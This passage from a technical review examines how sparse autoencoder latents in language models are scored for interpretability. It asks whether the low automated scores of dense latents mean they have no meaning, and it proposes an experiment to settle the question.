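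Output scores also helped to select latents for steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The output score would still miss a latent like 14325, because the score measures a rise in particular tokens.

A latent's input and output can both have clear descriptions that differ from each other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an AI agent describe both sides of 250 latents in Gemma 2 2B, and found reliable descriptions of both for 215. In 70.7% of these, the two meanings differed. One latent responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", with no apparent connection. *Enhancing Automated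 Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that output-based descriptions are often more abstract than input-based ones, and that combining them describes a latent more faithfully.

Some latents act mainly inside the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) worked from the weights of the model and SAE, without any text. By their thresholds, only about a quarter of latents in Gemma 2 promote a coherent set of tokens. They also identified latents that should direct attention in the next layer. As a check, they switched these latents off, which usually changed attention many times more than switching off a comparable latent. A latent with this role could have no clear pattern in the text it fires on or the tokens it promotes.

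Lists of strongest examples and promoted tokens can also fail to identify which latent changes the output. In a preliminary report from Anthropic, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features from cross-layer transcoders. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. It averaged 0.446 with the strongest examples and promoted tokens, and 0.355 when it could also see which later features each candidate affects. Ten groups is a small sample, and the lists should be only slightly better than guessing when the features are chosen to look alike. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a feature's effect from these lists alone.

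None of these studies reports results for dense latents, and few of the latents they tested would have been dense. The closest result on density is in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026). Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured how consistent each latent's effect on the logits was across contexts and how much steering with it disturbed latents in a later layer. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, predictions from firing frequency alone had a rank correlation of at most 0.22 with any of eight such measures. Other properties, such as the geometry of the decoder vectors, usually predicted them better.

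Duan's tests on new text also suggest that one description of a latent's effect may not fit every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) raises the same question. It reports that the average cosine between a latent's effect in one context and its mean effect was above 0.8 in Pythia-70M, but only about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These cosines cover the whole vocabulary, however, so the few tokens a latent promotes most could vary less between contexts than the cosines suggest.

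The weak link with firing frequency may not hold for dense latents. Duan excluded latents that fired almost everywhere, and the 300 latents from Gemma 2 2B had a mean frequency of 1%. So at most 30 of them could have fired on 10% or more of the texts, and probably far fewer did.

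## Whether low scores show an absence of meaning

Some people conclude from the low scores of dense latents that these latents have no meaning to describe, while others conclude that they have meanings the scoring pipeline can't detect.

### The argument for absence

Spelled out, the argument for absence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a latent has a meaning, a short description can express it.
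2. Given examples of the latent firing, the explainer will find that description.
3. Given that description, the scorer will produce a high score.
4. So a latent with a low score has no meaning.

Paulo and colleagues write only that some latents may have no simple interpretation, and that they expect their pipeline to give those latents poor scores. That could be true even if many meaningful latents also scored poorly.

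*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* rejects the assumption that a short description can express any meaning. It counts a latent as interpretable if a person who has seen examples can tell which other excerpts activate it, even if they can't say why. The assumption may also fail in other ways for some dense latents. If context-binding latents really are reusable slots, they need a different description for each text. The latent that promotes words beginning with R has a short description, but that description is of the model's output, and detection only tests descriptions of where a latent fires.

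The explainer seems fairly reliable for ordinary latents. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than those by Llama 70B, although they had tuned the prompts for Llama. If Llama were missing patterns in the examples, a stronger model should have raised scores more. But no explainer can find a pattern that its examples don't show, such as position in a document when every example is a 32-token excerpt.

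The scorer can fail even when the pattern is obvious. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, the study of a protein model, ran its intruder test on 20 controls with known patterns based on amino acids. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 17% of the time when its answers were limited to 16 tokens, slightly below the chance level of 20%, and 97% of the time when the limit was 512 tokens. Under the shorter limit, all 20 patterns would have looked meaningless. In the main survey, one latent scored 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.5, but a database of protein annotations supported its description, which linked it to zinc binding.

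A low score can still be evidence of absence, even if it isn't proof. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that a latent has no describable meaning by

$$\frac{P(\text{low score} \mid \text{no meaning})}{P(\text{low score} \mid \text{meaning})}$$

Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of all latents are meaningless and that 95% of those score low. If 20% of meaningful latents also score low, a low score raises the probability that a latent is meaningless from 50% to 83%. If 80% of meaningful latents score low, it raises the probability only to 54%. The first case is closer to that of rare latents, and the second to that of dense latents whose cause lies outside the window. Scoring artificial latents with known rules would help estimate how often meaningful latents score low.

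Human inspection of dense latents gives better evidence of an absence of meaning than low automated scores do. Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the latents aligned with the first principal component, and Anthropic had no plausible interpretation for four of its ten densest features. A person can read a whole document, so 32-token windows don't explain these failures. People could still miss the meaning of a latent that acts mainly on the output or mixes several quantities.

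### The argument from pipeline design

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. The standard protocols give low scores even to true descriptions of certain properties, such as position in a document.
2. Some dense latents track those properties.
3. So those latents score low because of the protocols.

Both premises have good support, but the conclusion also requires that the same latents would score well in a pipeline that could detect the properties. A latent that tracks position weakly and varies for many other reasons could score poorly in any test. This is probably true of latents that only just meet the position cut-off used by Sun and colleagues.

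Sun and colleagues identified many of the known examples but didn't score descriptions of them. Their tests show that certain latents correlate with position or word type, or affect the output, but not how much of each latent's firing a description could predict. No published study appears to have rescored identified dense latents with a corrected protocol.

Neurons, which typically fire much more often than SAE latents, provide some indirect evidence. Paulo and colleagues found neurons more interpretable when they counted only the most active ones on each token. This makes each neuron sparser without changing its weights, so the same neuron can score higher just because fewer of its activations count, as the design argument predicts. But the remaining activations are also the strongest, and these tend to be easier to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, accuracy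 was up to 20% higher on a latent's strongest tenth of activations than on its weakest. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep a random subset of a neuron's activations at the same density and see whether its score still rises.

### Dense latents with no known meaning

Even if the design argument succeeds completely, it would apply to only some dense latents. Sun and colleagues write that they have explained less than half of them. One of their six classes, the latents aligned with the first principal component, has a known geometry but no known meaning, so the share with a describable meaning may be even smaller.

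The cut-offs for the other classes are lenient. For instance, a latent counts as tracking meaningful words if word type predicts its firing with an AUC above 0.75. Sun and colleagues chose the cut-offs to illustrate how the classes vary across layers, and say they don't expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passes two tests, the researchers assign it to the class whose test they trust more.

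The tests for position, word type and context binding also lack a comparison with random directions of the same density. If a trained model's activations differ between content words and function words, almost any direction will reflect a little of that difference. This effect is unlikely to explain the strongest position latents, which are clear outliers, but it could account for some of the borderline cases.

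The directions of many dense latents also suggest a more mechanical role. Both Sun and colleagues and the earlier *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* report that some dense latents point along nearly the same line as the SAE's decoder bias. This bias is a constant vector added to every reconstruction, and it is usually close to the average activation. Such a latent can therefore adjust how much of that average the reconstruction contains. This would reduce the error on many tokens even if the adjustment didn't correspond to anything a person could name. The adjustment could also correspond to something meaningful, since the size of an activation vector may depend on the text.

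Other dense latents may be mixtures of sparse features, and Sun and colleagues say that telling these apart from true dense features remains an open problem. The protein study's test uses no written descriptions, so a bad explainer can't be the reason for its poor result on frequent latents. However, its judge relied heavily on amino-acid identity and could have missed subtler patterns.

### Mixtures and rotated axes

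A latent can also be hard to describe because it combines quantities that are each easy to describe. Suppose the model represents two quantities on every token: s, how far the token is into its sentence, and u, how uncertain the model is about the next token. They are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and they lie along perpendicular directions. As with any such pair of always-present features, the SAE might just as well learn axes rotated by 45 degrees within their plane:

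$$A = \frac{s+u}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad B = \frac{s-u}{\sqrt{2}}$$

With thresholds that make each latent fire on 20% of tokens, A fires when s + u is above 1.19, and B fires when s − u is above 1.19.

| Token | s | u | A fires | B fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in the sentence, next token fairly predictable | 1.5 | −0.5 | No | Yes |
| Late in the sentence, average uncertainty | 1.5 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
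| Early in the sentence, next token very uncertain | −0.5 | 2.0 | Yes | No |
| Somewhat late, somewhat uncertain | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | No |

An explainer that saw the three tokens on which A fires would struggle to find what they share. If it settles on "late in the sentence", and the scorer applies this to the 20% of tokens with the highest s, the description covers 57% of A's firings, but A does not fire on 43% of the tokens it covers. Adding "or where the next token is uncertain" raises coverage to 94% of the firings, but the description then applies to 36% of all tokens, and A does not fire on nearly half of those. The standard prompt also discourages listing alternatives like this, and detection heavily penalises broad descriptions of dense latents.

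The two quantities are nevertheless fully present in the plane. Each latent's projection alone explains half the variance in s, and the two together explain all of it, because s = (A + B)/√2. Researchers could look for the same pattern in real SAEs by predicting position from all the dense latents' projections together and comparing that with the prediction from the best single latent. Sun and colleagues tested latents one at a time, so they would have underestimated any quantity spread over several latents. Adding projections never worsens the fit to the original text, so the comparison would need new text and a random subspace of the same dimension as a baseline.

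Dense features don't always get mixed up like this. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. Their smallest example had five dense features, each firing 40% of the time, so an average of two were active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. These features switch on and off, which makes training favor the right axes. Sentence position varies continuously, so it is probably more prone to mixing than a feature such as being a noun.

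A low L0 can also cause latents to mix features. When one of the five features was correlated with the other four, lowering the L0 to 1.8 mixed part of that feature into the latents for the other four. In a larger example, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features throughout, and the latents for frequent features were the worst affected. Training encouraged this mixing because it reduced the error. At the same L0, the SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct features.

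In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with an L0 of around 200 were best for predicting known concepts from a few latents, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Some dense latents in public SAEs may therefore be mixtures that a higher L0 would separate. This seems to conflict with earlier reports that SAEs with a high L0 have more dense latents and lower frequency-weighted scores, but a higher L0 could make latents both purer and denser, and denser latents would score lower on the standard tests. Too high an L0 also caused mixing in the artificial data.

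A dense latent may score low because its axis is rotated relative to a few describable dense features, in which case some rotation of the dense subspace will make those features readable. It may instead be the sum of hundreds of rare features that the SAE missed. No rotation will help in that case, and the low score is accurate.

### What altered pipelines have shown

Changing the pipeline has sometimes changed scores a lot, but none of the tests below focused on dense latents. Paulo and colleagues found that window length hardly affected average scores, but dense latents are so few that even a large improvement in their scores would not have shown up in those averages.

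*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* removes the explainer. The researchers took the intruder test themselves on 56 latents and picked the right excerpt 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and only one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, but the human scores were mostly higher. An automated judge may therefore understate how much people can recognise.

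A variant of the same test could suit dense latents better, because it needs no text in which the latent is inactive. All five excerpts activate the latent, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified a weakly activating excerpt among four of the strongest in 51% of cases. When it had to find a strongly activating excerpt among weak ones, it did worse than chance, at about 13%. If a latent's strength reflects a gradual quantity such as sentence position, comparing different strengths makes more sense than comparing active and inactive text. But the excerpts are only 32 tokens long, so they would not show position in a whole document.

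Paulo and colleagues describe another method, in which the model explains its own latents using their directions instead of text. The prompt asks for the meaning of a placeholder word, and the researchers insert the latent's direction into the residual stream at that word. The model's answer serves as the description. This method doesn't depend on how often the latent fires, and for an antipodal pair, researchers could insert both directions and compare the answers. However, a direction that affects only the model's certainty might change how it answers without giving it anything to describe, and researchers still have to test the answer.

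Changing the SAE can affect scores as much as changing the scorer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines SAEs that bypass massive activations, the extremely large values that transformers produce on a few tokens, often including the first. On Pythia-1.4B, with Qwen2.5-32B as explainer and Mistral Small as scorer, the bypass raised the average AUC of the 100 most important latents from 0.551 to 0.732. When the two models swapped roles, the average rose from 0.669 to 0.743. The bypass lowered scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

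Without the bypass, replacing only the explainer and scorer raised the Pythia score from 0.551 to 0.669. A group of important latents can look almost meaningless with one pair of models and moderately interpretable with another. The comparison selects latents by importance, so it provides little evidence about density, but it is another reason not to treat one pipeline's score as a property of the latent.

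### Why a higher score would not settle it

If a corrected pipeline raised the scores of dense latents, the design argument would still need evidence that the new scores reflected meaning, partly because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can score about as well as those trained on trained models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, this depended on model size. Among Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the smallest scored clearly lower when randomised than when trained, but the fuzzing results for the largest overlapped.

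A further control replaced the vector for each input token with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Latents from this control scored close to chance, as latents with no consistent cause in the text should. The pipeline can therefore give low scores to some latents that lack meaning, even though its scores don't reliably distinguish learned features from simple patterns in the input.

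The study also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the randomised models, latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens scored lower. In the trained model, this link was weaker, and some latents that responded to very varied tokens still had accurate descriptions. A latent can be dense without responding to varied tokens, as when it fires only on "the". But many dense latents do respond to varied tokens, and the result shows that variety alone doesn't prevent a good description.

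Scores can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents in GPT-2 small. In most activating excerpts, the latent's strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but a rule that used only the number of marks, which depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

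In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, so they don't seem to have relied on this shortcut. Still, the test itself doesn't rule it out. Chen derives a general limit. If a rule uses only the marks, its score can't exceed

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the marks are distributed in correct and incorrect examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Matching the number and position of marks in the two groups therefore brings any such rule down to 0.5. This matters for dense latents because they have many marks per window, and small differences in how the software places them could be easy to notice.

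Chen treats a score as evidence for a description only if it beats every such rule on the same examples and falls when someone swaps in a description from another latent. In simulation on natural text cut at random points, the commercial model Jev passed the swap test easily, with an average correlation of 0.331 for the real descriptions and 0.013 for swapped ones.

This standard needs adjusting for position latents. A rule such as "predict more activity towards the end of the document" uses no description, but it is the correct answer for a late-position latent, so even a perfect description could not beat it. Swapping descriptions between latents is a fairer control here. The most demanding version would swap them within an antipodal pair, which should turn a positive correlation with the latent's projection into a negative one.

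### An experiment that could decide between the arguments

An experiment could separate the two arguments by scoring a fixed set of units repeatedly and changing one stage of the pipeline at a time. It would need four groups, matched as closely as possible by density and by how long the units stay on:

- dense latents that already have an identified property, such as sentence position or word type
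- dense latents with no identified property
- random directions, with thresholds set so that they fire as often as the latents
- artificial latents that follow a known rule

Half of the random directions should come from the whole residual stream and half from inside the dense subspace. If the latents score no better than random directions inside the subspace, their axes are probably arbitrary. If both also score better than directions from the whole residual stream, the subspace itself is easier to describe than chance would predict. Random directions still contain traces of real features, so a direction with added noise would be a useful extra control for a true absence of meaning.

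The order of the changes matters because a bad explainer and a bad test can both lower a position latent's score. The test should be corrected first. Researchers would give the scorer the true rule for each artificial latent and adjust the test, for example by using whole documents, until those rules scored well. They would then write descriptions of the identified latents by hand and score the same descriptions on both the standard and corrected tests, so any difference in scores would come from the test. Next, they would keep the corrected test and change only what the explainer is given, adding document positions, weaker activations or counterexamples. Finally, they would rotate the axes within the dense subspace, using separate text to choose the rotation.

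| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Hand-written descriptions of identified latents score much higher on the corrected test, and swapped descriptions do not | The standard test caused much of these latents' low scores |
| The corrected test raises scores for random directions by as much as for latents | The new test is easier, and the gain is not evidence of meaning |
| Scores rise only when the explainer sees different examples | The old descriptions were poor |
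| Scores rise only after rotation | The latents mix describable quantities |
| Artificial latents score well, but identified latents stay low | The identified properties explain little of when the latents fire |

The experiment would be affordable. It would require 8,960 scores, with 40 units in each group, 14 random draws of examples and four versions of the pipeline. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimate for the cheaper form of simulation, these would cost about $320 with 32-token windows, or roughly $2,600 if documents eight times as long cost eight times as much. One SAE may not have enough identified dense latents, so each group would probably have to combine units from several layers, with the same layers used for every group.

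The dense latents with no identified property would be the best test of whether low scores show an absence of meaning. If they scored no better than random directions even with better examples, rotated axes and the whole document available, that would be much stronger evidence that they have no meaning in terms of the text. Intervention scoring could then check whether they have a describable effect on the output.
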